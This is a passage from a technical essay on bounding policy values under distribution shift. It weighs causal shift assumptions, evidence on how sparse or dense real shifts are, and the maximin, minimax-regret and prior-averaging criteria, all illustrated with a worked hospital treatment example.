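In a canonical model, assuming that the target shares a mechanism with a source adds an equality constraint, and several of these constraints may tighten the bound together even if none does alone. In Jalaldoust and colleagues' two-variable example, the classifier's worst-case error is 95.75% when the analyst knows that the target shares one mechanism with each source, but 100% when the analyst knows about only one of the shared mechanisms.

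Extra populations can also lower a bound, depending on how the analyst uses them. Avery and colleagues' intervals can only widen with each new place. A third hospital with recovery rates of 0.7 and 0.3 would lower the bound from 0.61 to 0.46 if the analyst let each rate range over all the values observed. If the analyst instead assumed that all the hospitals and the target share one recovery mechanism, the third hospital's data would contradict that assumption and leave the shift set empty.

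Data on the target's inputs rule out every population with a different input mix. The analyst reweights the log to match the target's mix and computes a worst case only for recovery. If the target hospital reports that 40% of its cases are severe, and recovery may still shift by a factor of 2, the bound rises from 0.32 to 0.48.

With KL limits, this requires a separate dual problem for each value of the inputs, so the joint ball's single dual variable becomes a function of the inputs. Wang, Ren and colleagues fit this function with splines and correct for its estimation error, so the error in the bound still shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. To learn a policy, they fit one such function for each action instead of one for every candidate policy.

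## Whether plausible shifts can be known in advance

Causal restrictions are useful only if analysts can tell in advance which mechanisms will change. To predict this, they can use general ideas about how populations change or data about past changes.

### Separate changes and sparse changes

Causal restrictions usually combine two ideas. The first is that mechanisms can change separately, so a new mix of patients leaves the recovery rates unchanged. The second, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis, is that few mechanisms change at once. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) states it as the claim that shifts come from changes in only a subset of a model's mechanisms. If the hypothesis holds, an analyst would need to repair only part of a causal model after a shift. *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and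 Representation Learning* (2024) gives this as a main argument for the efficiency of causal models.

The fact that mechanisms can change independently doesn't imply that only a few will change at once. Referrals, drugs and staffing at the clinic can each change without the others, but a merger with another hospital could change all three in a month. The hypothesis that only a subset of mechanisms changes is also weak as stated, because it would hold even if 19 out of 20 changed. An analyst needs to know that few mechanisms will change, and which ones.

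Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, argue that many real shifts are dense, meaning that numerous small, random changes affect every part of the distribution. Their model divides a population into many equally likely pieces and multiplies the probability of each piece by an independent random weight. Let $\delta$ be the relative spread of the weights divided by the square root of the number of pieces. The average reward in a group $G$ then moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of about

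$$\delta\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid G)}{P(G)}}.$$

If the clinic treats everyone and $\delta=0.1$, the recovery rate typically changes by about 4 points for mild cases and 9 points for severe ones, and the share of severe cases changes by about 5 points. Every mechanism changes a little, so any selection diagram that omits a node is wrong. Defenders of the joint ball have this kind of diffuse shift in mind.

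Jeong and Rothenhäusler's evidence comes from gene activity in 44 human tissues. They took 1,000 random pairs of genes and compared how strongly each pair varied together in different tissues. For one pair of tissues, the values in one tissue explained 71% of the variation in the other, but for another pair only 2%. The random-shift model can produce both patterns, and Jeong and Rothenhäusler know of no other shift model that implies the first. But the evidence is indirect, because they didn't count how many mechanisms stayed the same, and tissues may differ from one another in other ways than hospitals do.

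*Learning under random distributional shifts* (Bansak, Paulson and Rothenhäusler, 2023) combines the two views. In its model, the inputs can change in any way, while many small shocks affect how outcomes depend on the inputs.

### Counting the features that shift

Singh and colleagues' ROPE method requires an expert to name the features that will shift. They counted shifted features in real data by comparing census data from ten US states, loans from before and after 2006, and data from 11 hospitals. Only 4 of the 28 loan features (14%) shifted. A few pairs of states differed in every census feature, but in all other comparisons only some features shifted.

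These counts don't directly measure changed mechanisms. For each feature, Singh and colleagues tested whether its distribution given all the other features was the same in both datasets, and the other features can include its effects as well as its causes. Suppose the resistant strain reaches the clinic and nothing else changes. The test would flag recovery, the only feature whose mechanism changed. It would also flag severity, although the clinic still receives the same mix of patients, because fewer severe patients now recover and the share of severe cases among treated patients who recover falls from 28% to 23%. If the strain doesn't affect untreated patients, the test would flag treatment as a third feature, because recovery is now weaker evidence that a severe patient received the drug.

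A change in one mechanism can cause a test to flag that mechanism's variable and all of the variable's direct causes. This makes shifts look less sparse than they are, which could strengthen the loan result's support for the hypothesis. A test can also miss changes when there isn't enough data, which could weaken that support. If shifts are dense, the number of flagged features depends mostly on the sample size. The counts also cover only features, so they don't show how often the outcome's own mechanism changes.

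### Changes in inputs and changes in outcomes

ROPE assumes that the distribution of outcomes given the inputs stays the same. Experiments repeated at many sites are a good test of this assumption, because each site randomises the treatment and measures the same outcome. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) analysed 680 such studies from 65 sites, covering 25 hypotheses in the social sciences. For each pair of sites, they used the full results from one site but only the participants' characteristics from the other, such as age, gender, education and political ideology. They adjusted the first site's result for the differences in these characteristics and computed a 95% prediction interval for the second site's result.

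The intervals contained the second site's result less than 95% of the time. Coverage was sometimes lower than without adjustment, because the adjusted intervals understated the remaining uncertainty. Differences between sites remained even in a project whose leader had invited laboratories where the original finding was expected to hold. Jin and colleagues also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which changes in recorded characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites. More detailed records might have explained more, but many real logs are no more detailed than these.

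To compare the two kinds of shift, let $P(z)$ and $Q(z)$ be the shares of each severity group in the source and target, and let $m(z)$ and $m^*(z)$ be their recovery rates under treatment. The change in value is then

$$V_{\text{target}}-V_{\text{source}}=\sum_z\big(Q(z)-P(z)\big)m(z)+\sum_z Q(z)\big(m^*(z)-m(z)\big).$$

The first sum comes from the inputs and the second from outcomes given the inputs. To standardise the two kinds of shift, Jin and colleagues divided the second sum by the standard deviation of the part of the outcome that the inputs don't explain, and measured the input shift by how many standard deviations the average characteristics had moved. On this scale, the outcome shift was usually smaller.

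This is consistent with the poor results of the adjustments, because even a large shift in the inputs has little effect on the result if the inputs explain little of the outcome. In the clinic, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations lowers the value by 0.037 if it is in severity and by 0.074 if it is in recovery given severity.

The pattern could help an analyst set a limit on how much recovery changes. Suppose the target hospital reports that 40% of its cases are severe, which is 0.22 standard deviations above the clinic's 30%. If the standardised shift in recovery is no larger than that, the value is at least $0.74-0.08=0.66$. With the same mix of cases, a factor-of-2 limit on recovery gave a lower bound of only 0.48. Jin and colleagues used this idea to build prediction intervals that kept valid coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

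But the 0.66 relies on a pattern from studies in which the laboratories followed the same protocol and tried to avoid differences. Jin and colleagues warn that their random-shift explanation may not apply if, for example, one study recruits university students and another only middle-aged people. A hospital in a different health system could differ from the clinic at least as much.

Similar problems arise with tabular data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) provides a benchmark of 7,650 shifts between places in data on income, mobility and public health coverage. It focuses on changes in outcomes given inputs, and notes that the source data may then reveal little about the target. The benchmark's size doesn't show how common or large these changes are.

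A smaller test by Jeong and Rothenhäusler suggests that they can matter. They predicted incomes in Texas and Washington State using data from California, then added data from Puerto Rico. After this addition, giving each place's data a single weight kept the error low, but reweighting individual records to match the target's inputs didn't. The relationship between income and the recorded inputs probably differs between Puerto Rico and those states.

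### Testing which mechanisms changed

An analyst with data from several places can test each mechanism separately. Avery and colleagues combine the source data with data from another place and label each record with its dataset, $B$. They then test whether each variable is independent of $B$ given its direct causes, and treat its mechanism as uncertain if the test rejects independence. The resistant strain would change recovery given severity and treatment, but it wouldn't change severity, so this test avoids the false alarms in the feature counts.

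In the Michigan voting data, the tests flagged more than half of the variables: year of birth, household size, votes in three earlier primaries and the reward. The reward was bound to differ because the simulated letter costs differed, but even so, this isn't a very sparse shift.

These tests can easily miss a real change. Suppose the strain has reached another hospital and lowered recovery among treated severe patients from 50% to 40%. With 100 such patients in each dataset, a test at the 5% level detects the fall only about 30% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes about 390 patients in each. Avery and colleagues offer an optional correction for multiple tests, and correcting for three variables would reduce the 30% to about 16%. The correction reduces false alarms, which only loosen the bound, but it also makes the tests miss more real changes, which can make the bound invalid.

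A safer method is to compute a confidence interval for each change and include the whole interval in the shift set. If two datasets of 100 patients each had a recovery rate of 50%, the 95% interval would still include a fall of about 14 points.

Even unlimited data may not reveal that an unmeasured cause can change. In the frailty example, two hospitals with the same share of frail patients and the same treatment habits would have identical recovery rates in their logs, so the test would find no difference. But recovery under treatment would be lower at a third hospital with frailer patients. Changes can also cancel out, for example if a hospital has frailer patients but a better drug. For sequential decisions, Wibowo and colleagues leave to future research the problem of using interaction data to identify which component changed.

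### What past variation leaves out

Past data can't show how a mechanism will change if it has never changed before. If a mechanism stayed the same in ten independent comparisons, the probability that it changes in the next one could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. That limit assumes the next comparison comes from the same process, so it may not apply to a new epidemic.

Past data can also understate the size of a change. If cities are interchangeable, a coefficient in a new city falls outside the range of its values in $n$ earlier cities with probability $2/(n+1)$. Avery and colleagues set their intervals for the voting data from five cities, so each coefficient has a one in three chance of falling outside that range, and a one in six chance of doing so in the harmful direction. The bound can still hold, because it assumes that all the coefficients take their worst values together,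 but an analyst can't rely on that assumption to exactly offset intervals that are too narrow.

### Wrong graphs and wrong shift sets

An analyst has to know a variable's direct causes to test whether its mechanism has changed. Suppose the analyst omits the arrow from severity to recovery. If the severe share rises from 30% to 50% and nothing else changes, recovery among treated patients falls from 74% to 65%. The analyst would wrongly conclude that the recovery mechanism had changed too.

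Avery and colleagues tested how well their structural-equation method tolerates mistakes by the analyst. As they redirected more randomly chosen arrows in the graph, the bias of the bound became more variable, because some arrows matter much more than others. The results also became more variable as they left shifting variables out of the optimisation, until they had left out all of them and nothing could vary. Assuming uniform instead of normal noise made little difference, even in a noisier version of the synthetic data.

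These tests measured average bias and its spread, but a user of a lower bound also needs to know how often the bound is too high. If an analyst overlooks a mechanism that shifts, the omission can only raise an exactly computed bound. For example, if the clinic's mix and recovery can each shift by a factor of 2, an analyst who overlooks the change in recovery would report a lower bound of 0.66 instead of 0.32.

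Avery and colleagues point out that their method can represent some uncertainty about the graph. An analyst who is unsure about an arrow can include it and let its coefficient range over an interval that contains zero. This doesn't help if nobody has thought of the arrow, or if it may point the other way.

They couldn't determine the direction of every arrow in their own voting graph from the data. They learned the graph with the PC algorithm, which uses conditional independences in the data, and added background knowledge, for example, that a vote can't affect an earlier election. When an arrow's direction was still ambiguous, they ran the algorithm several times and kept the most common result. This is a practical way to get a single graph, but it doesn't provide evidence about directions that the data can't determine.

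### Bounds without a single graph

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same conditional independences. Observational data can't distinguish such graphs without further assumptions, but the graphs can imply different policy values after a shift. Suppose a blood marker is high in 80% of severe cases and 20% of mild ones, and has no direct effect on recovery. The analyst expects only the marker's mechanism to change, raising the share of patients with a high reading from 38% to 60%. If the marker causes severity, the share of severe cases rises to 42% and the value of treating everyone falls to 0.73. If severity causes the marker, the share of severe cases doesn't change and the value stays at 0.78.

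The analyst could compute the bound for every equivalent graph and report the lowest. That bound is valid if the true graph is one of them and the assumptions about which mechanisms may shift are correct. But there can be millions of equivalent graphs, such as 3.6 million for ten variables when every pair is directly linked.

Park and Lee use a similar idea to narrow down actions. Their algorithm starts from a partial ancestral graph, which summarises the graphs that the data can't distinguish, including graphs with hidden common causes. It looks for sets of variables that could be the best to control in at least one of these graphs. This keeps an agent from discarding an action just because it looks bad in one possible graph. The algorithm doesn't bound an action's value across all the graphs.

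Another option is to assume only a causal order, which specifies which variables could affect which others. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification Under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, let each variable depend on all earlier ones and on a hidden cause shared by all variables. This covers every graph consistent with the order. For discrete variables, a linear program over the probabilities of each combination of responses finds sharp bounds. Five binary variables have about two billion combinations, but these can be grouped by the record they produce and whether the event of interest occurs, which leaves at most 64 classes.

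For the treat-everyone policy, the only order that matters is that treatment comes before recovery. The resulting interval is 0.435 to 0.845, the same as with no assumption about how the doctors chose. Rossetto and Antonucci acknowledge that a full graph generally gives narrower bounds.

The program also describes a single population, so the analyst still has to limit how the target population may differ from it. If each combination of responses could become twice as common, the lower bound would fall from 0.435 to zero.

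### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) give a strong argument for keeping causal graphs despite their uncertainty. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, they prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough class of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. Regret here is measured against the best policy for each population.

In their setting, the agent observes some variables, makes one decision and knows which shift has occurred. The possible shifts are local interventions and all random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable without reference to any other, for example by fixing its value or adding a constant.

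The proof recovers the causal model from the mixtures of interventions at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose an agent can pay 0.3 for a bet that returns 1 if $Y=1$. An intervention sets $X$ to 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise sets $Y$ to 0. An optimal agent bets if $p\,P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))>0.3$. If it starts betting at $p=0.5$, $P(Y=1\mid do(X=1))$ must be 0.6. Repeating the procedure with $X$ set to 0 shows whether $X$ affects the probability of $Y$. An agent with a regret of up to 0.03 could switch anywhere from $p=0.45$ to $p=0.55$, so the inferred probability would be between 0.55 and 0.67.

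Richens and Everitt prove that, for almost all environments that meet their assumptions, optimal decisions under all these mixtures determine the graph and the probabilities of every variable that affects the reward. If the regret is small but not zero, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to the regret, and weak arrows may be impossible to detect. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

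The theorem requires robustness to shifts in all the environment's variables, and at least some of these shifts must change the best policy. It also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the variables that determine the reward. Richens and Everitt expect they could relax this assumption, but it currently excludes the clinic, where treatment affects recovery. Treating recovery as part of the reward function wouldn't help, because the theorem assumes that function is known.

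Even if the theorem covered the clinic, it wouldn't show that a particular analyst's graph is right. The theorem shows that a causal model can be inferred from good decisions under many shifts, but an analyst with one log has no record of such decisions. In Richens and Everitt's example, a system must predict a label from features after a shift. Doing this well under all the shifts requires knowing whether the label causes the features or the reverse. Data from one population generally can't determine this, so although the theorem supports using causal models, it also gives the analyst reason to doubt their own graph.

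A policy can also have a good worst-case value without having low regret. In the earlier example of drugs and surgery, choosing at random had the better worst-case value, but if 70% of patients are older, its cure rate is 8 percentage points lower than that of giving everyone the drug. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that a method needs a causal model to provide a valid lower bound.

The analyst also can't learn which shifts to expect from a correct causal model, which only predicts what would happen if a mechanism changed. Richens and Everitt's agent knows which change has occurred before it decides, but the clinic's managers have to choose their shift set before they know whether the resistant strain will arrive.

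## Whether the worst case is the right basis for choosing a policy

Managers usually have to choose between several policies. They could adopt the one with the highest worst-case value, called the maximin policy. Two other criteria use the same shift set and can lead to a different choice. Under minimax regret, managers measure how far each policy falls short of the best available one in each population, and choose the policy whose largest shortfall is smallest. Under averaging, they put a prior (a probability distribution) on the possible shifts and choose the policy with the highest expected value.

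Suppose the target hospital currently treats no one and can't assess severity before treatment, so its options are to treat everyone or to keep treating no one. Untreated patients recover with probability 0.7 if mild and 0.6 if severe. If a share $q$ of patients are severe, treating everyone has value $0.9-0.4q$ and treating no one has value $0.7-0.1q$. Treating everyone is better when fewer than two thirds of patients are severe.

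### Comparing policies in the same population

Suppose $q$ lies between 0.1 and 0.6. The value of treating everyone is then between 0.66 and 0.86, and the value of treating no one is between 0.64 and 0.69. These ranges overlap, but in any single population the difference is $0.2-0.3q$, which is between 0.02 and 0.17. Treating everyone is therefore better for every $q$ in this range, so the managers don't need a criterion to choose between the policies. Subtracting the ends of the two ranges would give a difference anywhere from −0.03 to 0.22, but −0.03 would require 60% severe cases when everyone is treated and 10% when no one is.

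The analyst should therefore bound $V_Q(\pi_1)-V_Q(\pi_2)$ directly, with the same $Q$ in both terms. Many of the earlier methods can do this with small changes. In ROPE, for example, the analyst replaces each group's value with the difference between the two policies' values for that group, which is 0.2 for mild cases and −0.1 for severe ones.

The same applies to hidden confounding. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding*, compare a proposed policy with the one that produced the log. They show that uncertainty about people whom neither policy selects often cancels out of the comparison. For accuracy, bounding the difference between the policies directly narrows the interval by at least twice the width of that uncertainty. It doesn't narrow the interval for the share of selected people who have the condition, because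 that share doesn't depend on people whom neither policy selects.

At the original clinic, where severity is known, the managers might compare two policies: treating everyone and treating only the mild cases. With no assumption about how the doctors chose whom to treat, the first policy's value is between 0.435 and 0.845, and the second's is between 0.351 and 0.941. Subtracting these ranges gives a difference between −0.51 and 0.49, which is wider than necessary because both policies treat the mild cases. Only the severe cases can make a difference, and they limit it to between −0.16 and 0.14. This still doesn't settle the choice, but the wrong policy would lose at most 16 recoveries per 100 patients.

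### Maximin

If $q$ can now go up to 0.8, either policy could be better. The prior in the last column makes every $q$ from 0.1 to 0.8 equally likely.

| Policy | Value at $q=0.1$ | Value at $q=0.8$ | Largest regret | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| Treat no one | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.655 |
| Treat a random 81% | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

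The maximin choice is to treat no one, because that policy has the highest worst-case value, 0.62. Wald (1950) developed the general theory behind this criterion in *Statistical Decision Functions*. He claims only that minimising the maximum risk "seems, in general, to be a reasonable solution" when no prior exists or the experimenter doesn't know it. This argument doesn't favour maximin over minimax regret. In Wald's treatment of hypothesis tests, a correct decision has zero loss, so his risk is already a kind of regret. *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification* recommends minimax regret for a similar reason, because a prior can be hard to specify.

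In 1989, the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave maximin a different foundation. They proved that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms exactly when the person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex set of probability distributions. Two of the axioms do most of the work:

- Mixing two options with the same certain outcome, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is preferred.
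- Someone who is indifferent between two options never prefers either of them to a mixture of the two.

The earlier choice between a drug and surgery illustrates the second axiom, because choosing between them at random had a better worst case than either treatment alone. The theorem supports taking a minimum over a set of distributions but doesn't specify the set, which comes from the person's preferences. A manager who accepts the axioms and believes that $q$ could be as high as 0.8 doesn't have to include 0.8 in that set.

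The main objection is that maximin can make evidence useless. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2023), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove that keeping the status quo whatever the data show is maximin if the status quo is the better option in its own worst case. The hospital's status quo meets this condition. Suppose that its managers could first check the severity of 50 patients, and would treat everyone if fewer than two thirds of them were severe. If $q=0.8$, they would wrongly treat everyone about 1.4% of the time, which would lower the expected value from 0.62 to 0.6194. Maximin rejects the plan because of this loss, although the plan would gain almost 17 points if $q$ were 0.1.

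A defender of maximin can reply that the managers should look at the sample before they set the limits. If 15 of the 50 patients are severe, a 95% confidence interval for $q$ runs from about 0.18 to 0.45. Over that interval, treating everyone has the higher worst-case value, 0.72 against 0.655. For most of the bounds in the earlier sections, the analyst likewise builds the shift set around the logged distribution. This answers the objection about ignoring data, but maximin still gives up 17 points at one end of the original range to gain 4 at the other. That trade makes sense if a low value would be disastrous, for instance if a regulator would close the hospital when recovery fell below 60%, but it is hard to justify without a threshold of this kind.

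### Minimax regret

The regret of a policy $\pi$ in population $Q$ is

$$R_Q(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V_Q(\pi')-V_Q(\pi).$$

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed this measure in 1951 in response to Wald, and Charles Manski brought it into the study of treatment choice in 2004. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, interprets the largest regret as the most a policymaker could owe if required to compensate everyone harmed by a wrong decision. In the example, treating everyone leads to at most 4 fewer recoveries per 100 patients than the better option, and treating no one leads to up to 17 fewer.

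Regret doesn't change when every policy's value shifts by the same amount. Suppose that only two target hospitals are possible, one with 10% severe cases and one with 80%, and that poor facilities lower recovery at the first by 30 points under either policy. The regrets stay the same, so the managers would still treat everyone. The maximin choice switches from treating no one to treating everyone because the first hospital now has the lower values, even though the effect of treatment hasn't changed at either hospital. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows that training a model for the worst case doesn't guarantee low regret in every possible population, but that minimising the largest regret does under suitable conditions.

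Suppose the choice is between treating everyone and treating no one, and the benefit of treatment lies between $L<0$ and $U>0$. Treating everyone has a regret of at most $-L$, and treating no one has a regret of at most $U$. Treating everyone therefore has the smaller maximum regret if the midpoint of the bounds is above zero. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (2026) derives a rule of this form for patients whose probability of benefiting is only known to lie within bounds. In that rule, the midpoint has to exceed a threshold that depends on the costs and benefits of treatment.

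If the hospital can treat a random share of patients, it can do better still. Treating a share $a$ has a regret of $(1-a)U$ if the benefit is $U$ and $-aL$ if it is $L$. These are equal at

$$a=\frac{U}{U-L}=\frac{0.17}{0.17+0.04}\approx0.81,$$

which limits the regret to 0.032. As Montiel Olea and colleagues note, Manski had shown that this share is the unique minimax-regret choice when the bounds are known.

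When the bounds have to be estimated, the best choice may no longer be unique. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a policymaker who has estimates of a policy's effect in other countries and assumes that the effect changes only gradually with the countries' characteristics. If the bounds are wide enough compared with the sampling error, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret. In their illustration, the estimated effect in the most similar country has a standard error of 3.9, and the true effect there could differ from the effect at home by up to 18.75. If the estimate is 19, one optimal rule applies the policy to everyone and another applies it to about 91% of people. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the rule that randomises least often, which is a useful way to break ties, though some hospitals would refuse to randomise at all.

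A more basic objection is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the hospital could also operate on everyone, which would cure 90% of severe cases but only 40% of mild ones. If the hospital doesn't randomise, the largest regrets are now 0.22 for treating everyone, 0.18 for treating no one and 0.41 for operating. The managers would switch from treating everyone to treating no one because of an operation they won't perform. A defender can reply that the operation does change how much the hospital could lose. If 80% of patients are severe, operating would cure 80% of all patients, and both other policies miss most of that gain. But then the analyst has to list the alternatives carefully, since leaving one out can change the recommendation.

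Opocher adds that the populations with the largest regret are often implausible, a weakness minimax regret shares with maximin. One remedy he suggests is to recompute the worst case using only the distributions that remain possible after the data arrive.

### Averaging over shifts

With a prior $\mu$ on the shifts, the managers choose the policy with the highest $E_{Q\sim\mu}[V_Q(\pi)]$. Since the value is linear in $Q$, this expectation equals the policy's value in the average population, $\bar Q=E_{\mu}[Q]$. Under the uniform prior, the average share of severe cases is 0.45, so the managers would treat everyone.

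A prior centred on the logged population therefore gives the same ranking as ordinary off-policy evaluation, however spread out it is. This applies to random shifts like those of Jeong and Rothenhäusler if the shifts are as likely to help as to harm. Averaging changes the decision only if the analyst expects the population to move in a particular direction. Managers who also care about how much results vary would have to average something other than the recovery rate, such as a utility that penalises very low rates.

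The usual objection to using a prior is Wald's, that nobody knows it. In a simple problem, the managers may not need to know much about it. Here they only have to judge whether the expected share of severe cases is above or below two thirds. That is easier than agreeing on a whole distribution, and probably easier than agreeing on the most extreme possible share. With many uncertain mechanisms, the prior also has to describe how their changes are related, and experts may have little basis for judging that.

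Wald's own results make it harder to reject priors altogether. He proved that, under fairly weak conditions, a minimax rule is also the best rule for some prior, which he called least favourable. Lehmann (1952), in *On the Existence of Least Favorable Distributions*, showed that such a prior exists under even weaker conditions when there are finitely many decisions. In the hospital example, managers who follow maximin act as if they were certain that 80% of patients will be severe cases. Those who treat 81% of patients to minimise regret act as if there were an 81% chance that 80% of patients will be severe cases and a 19% chance that 10% will be. Managers may not believe either prior, but examining the one their criterion implies is a good way to check whether it gives too much weight to an extreme case.

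### The game between policy and population

Wald described a decision problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player chooses the policy and an imaginary opponent chooses the population. It can matter who chooses first, because

$$\max_\pi\min_Q V_Q(\pi)\;\le\;\min_Q\max_\pi V_Q(\pi).$$

On the left, the opponent sees the policy before choosing the population, while on the right the managers see the population before choosing the policy, which can only help them. If the two sides are equal, there is a saddle point, a policy and a population that are each the best reply to the other. This holds whenever both sets are convex and compact and the value is linear in each choice.

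Allowing randomised policies makes the set of policies convex. In the drug and surgery example, the highest worst-case value that any policy achieves is 0.52 without randomisation and 0.60 with it. If the policy could instead be chosen after the shift is known, the worst shift would still allow a value of 0.60, which occurs when half of the patients are older. The two values are equal with randomisation, so there is a saddle point.

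Avery and colleagues find the worst population first and then the policy. This approach can fail even at a saddle point. When half of the patients are older, every rule that ignores age cures 60% of patients, so considering only that population gives no reason to choose treatments at random instead of giving everyone the drug.

The shift set may also not be convex. Suppose only two hospitals are possible, one with 30% older patients and one with 70%. The managers can still guarantee only 0.60 if they must choose a rule before learning which hospital it is, but if they learn this first, they can reach 0.68 at either one, a gain of 8 points.

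Independent mechanism shifts cause the same problem when the causal graph says that two variables are independent. Suppose each patient is severe with probability $q$ and, independently, arrives during a staff shortage with probability $s$. In one population both probabilities are 0.2, and in another both are 0.8. In an equal mixture of the two, half of the patients are severe and half arrive during a shortage, but 34% have both problems instead of the 25% that independence would imply. The mixture therefore isn't in the shift set. (Separate limits on severity and on recovery within each severity group do form a convex set, because mixing two such populations only produces recovery rates in between.)

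For a fixed policy, adding the mixtures makes no difference to the worst-case value:

$$E_{\lambda Q_1+(1-\lambda)Q_2}[Y(\pi)]=\lambda E_{Q_1}[Y(\pi)]+(1-\lambda)E_{Q_2}[Y(\pi)]\ge\min_{i}E_{Q_i}[Y(\pi)].$$

If patients fail to recover only when they are severely ill and arrive during a shortage, 34% of patients in the mixture fail to recover, compared with 64% in the population with both probabilities at 0.8. The maximin policy is therefore the same with or without the mixtures. The minimax-regret policy is also the same, because regret is a convex function of $Q$ and mixing can't raise its maximum. Mixtures can lower only the right side of the inequality, where the managers see the population before choosing a policy.

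The worst case can still be hard to find. In *Efficient Transfer Learning via Causal Bounds*, Gong, You and Zhang (2025) note that bounding a causal effect over a set of structural causal models, defined by constraints on their joint distribution, is generally a non-convex problem. They draw random models from the set, improve them by local optimisation, and use the resulting bounds in causal bandits. Their estimates converge to the true bounds as the number of draws grows, but a search that stops early has the same weakness as Jalaldoust and colleagues' neural search.

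### Choosing a policy from estimated bounds

Often the analyst can only bound a policy's value even in the source population. Ben-Michael (2025), in *Partial identification via conditional linear programs*, gives a general method for choosing a policy in this case. For people with characteristics $x$, let $p$ contain the unknown probabilities, $b(x)$ the quantities that the data determine, and $c(x,\pi(x))$ the payoffs under the policy. The lower bound on the policy's value is

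$$\theta_L(\pi)=E\Big[\min_{p\ge0,\;Ap=b(X)}c(X,\pi(X))^\top p\Big],$$

and the analyst chooses the policy that maximises an estimate of it.

For severe cases at the original clinic, $p$ has eight entries, one for each combination of whether the patient was treated, would recover if treated, and would recover if untreated. The log fixes four sums of these entries. For example, 40% of severe patients were treated and recovered, and 12% were untreated and recovered. The recovery rate is therefore at least 0.40 if all severe patients are treated and at least 0.12 if none are, so the method recommends treatment. Untreated severe patients recovered more often in the log (60% against 50%), but their lower bound is smaller because doctors treated 80% of severe cases, leaving less evidence about not treating. A policy chosen by its lower bound therefore tends to copy past practice. Minimax regret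 narrowly favors not treating, because the benefit of treatment lies between −0.52 and 0.48, with a midpoint of −0.02.

Ben-Michael's method can also handle minimax regret, but only when regret is measured against the best policy of any kind. Measuring it against the best policy within a restricted class would require a different method. If the target hospital can't assess severity, the largest regrets are 0.04 and 0.17 relative to the best policy in the restricted class, and 0.08 and 0.18 relative to an ideal policy that treats only mild cases.

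The estimate of $b(x)$ often comes from a flexible machine-learning model, whose errors would carry over into the bound. Ben-Michael corrects for this with the dual of each linear program, whose solution gives the change in the bound when an entry of $b(x)$ changes. The analyst multiplies these sensitivities by the model's estimated errors and adds the average to the bound. If the payoffs are known, errors in $b(x)$ can lead the solver to the wrong dual solution, but the resulting bound is still valid, only looser. An alternative version smooths the problem by adding an entropy term. This makes the bound slightly too high, so the analyst has to shrink the term as the data accumulate.

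Subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the estimated lower bound accounts for sampling error, as in Bennett and colleagues' method. With 1,000 records, the lower bound of 0.435 for treating everyone has a standard error of 0.016, so a 95% lower confidence bound would typically be about 0.41.

This isn't enough if the analyst chose the policy using the same records. Suppose that 20 policies all have a true lower bound of 0.435 and their estimates have independent errors of this size. The highest estimate will be about 0.03 too high on average, and there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 confidence bounds is above 0.435. The analyst can choose the policy with half of the records and compute its bound from the other half, subtracting about 0.036 from the estimate. Another option is to correct the confidence level for 20 comparisons and subtract about 0.044. Real policies often agree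 on many patients, so their errors are correlated and the problem is usually smaller.

A worst case over a density-ratio or KL ball adds another upward bias, because the analyst chooses the dual variable to maximise a quantity computed from the sample. With only one patient treated under the policy, the estimated worst case is that patient's outcome. This estimate averages 0.78 in the clinic, whereas the true bound with a factor of 2 is 0.56. Mandal reduces the bias by splitting the sample. For a density-ratio ball, choosing the dual variable on one part of the data and averaging over the other gives a bound that is, on average, no higher than the true one.
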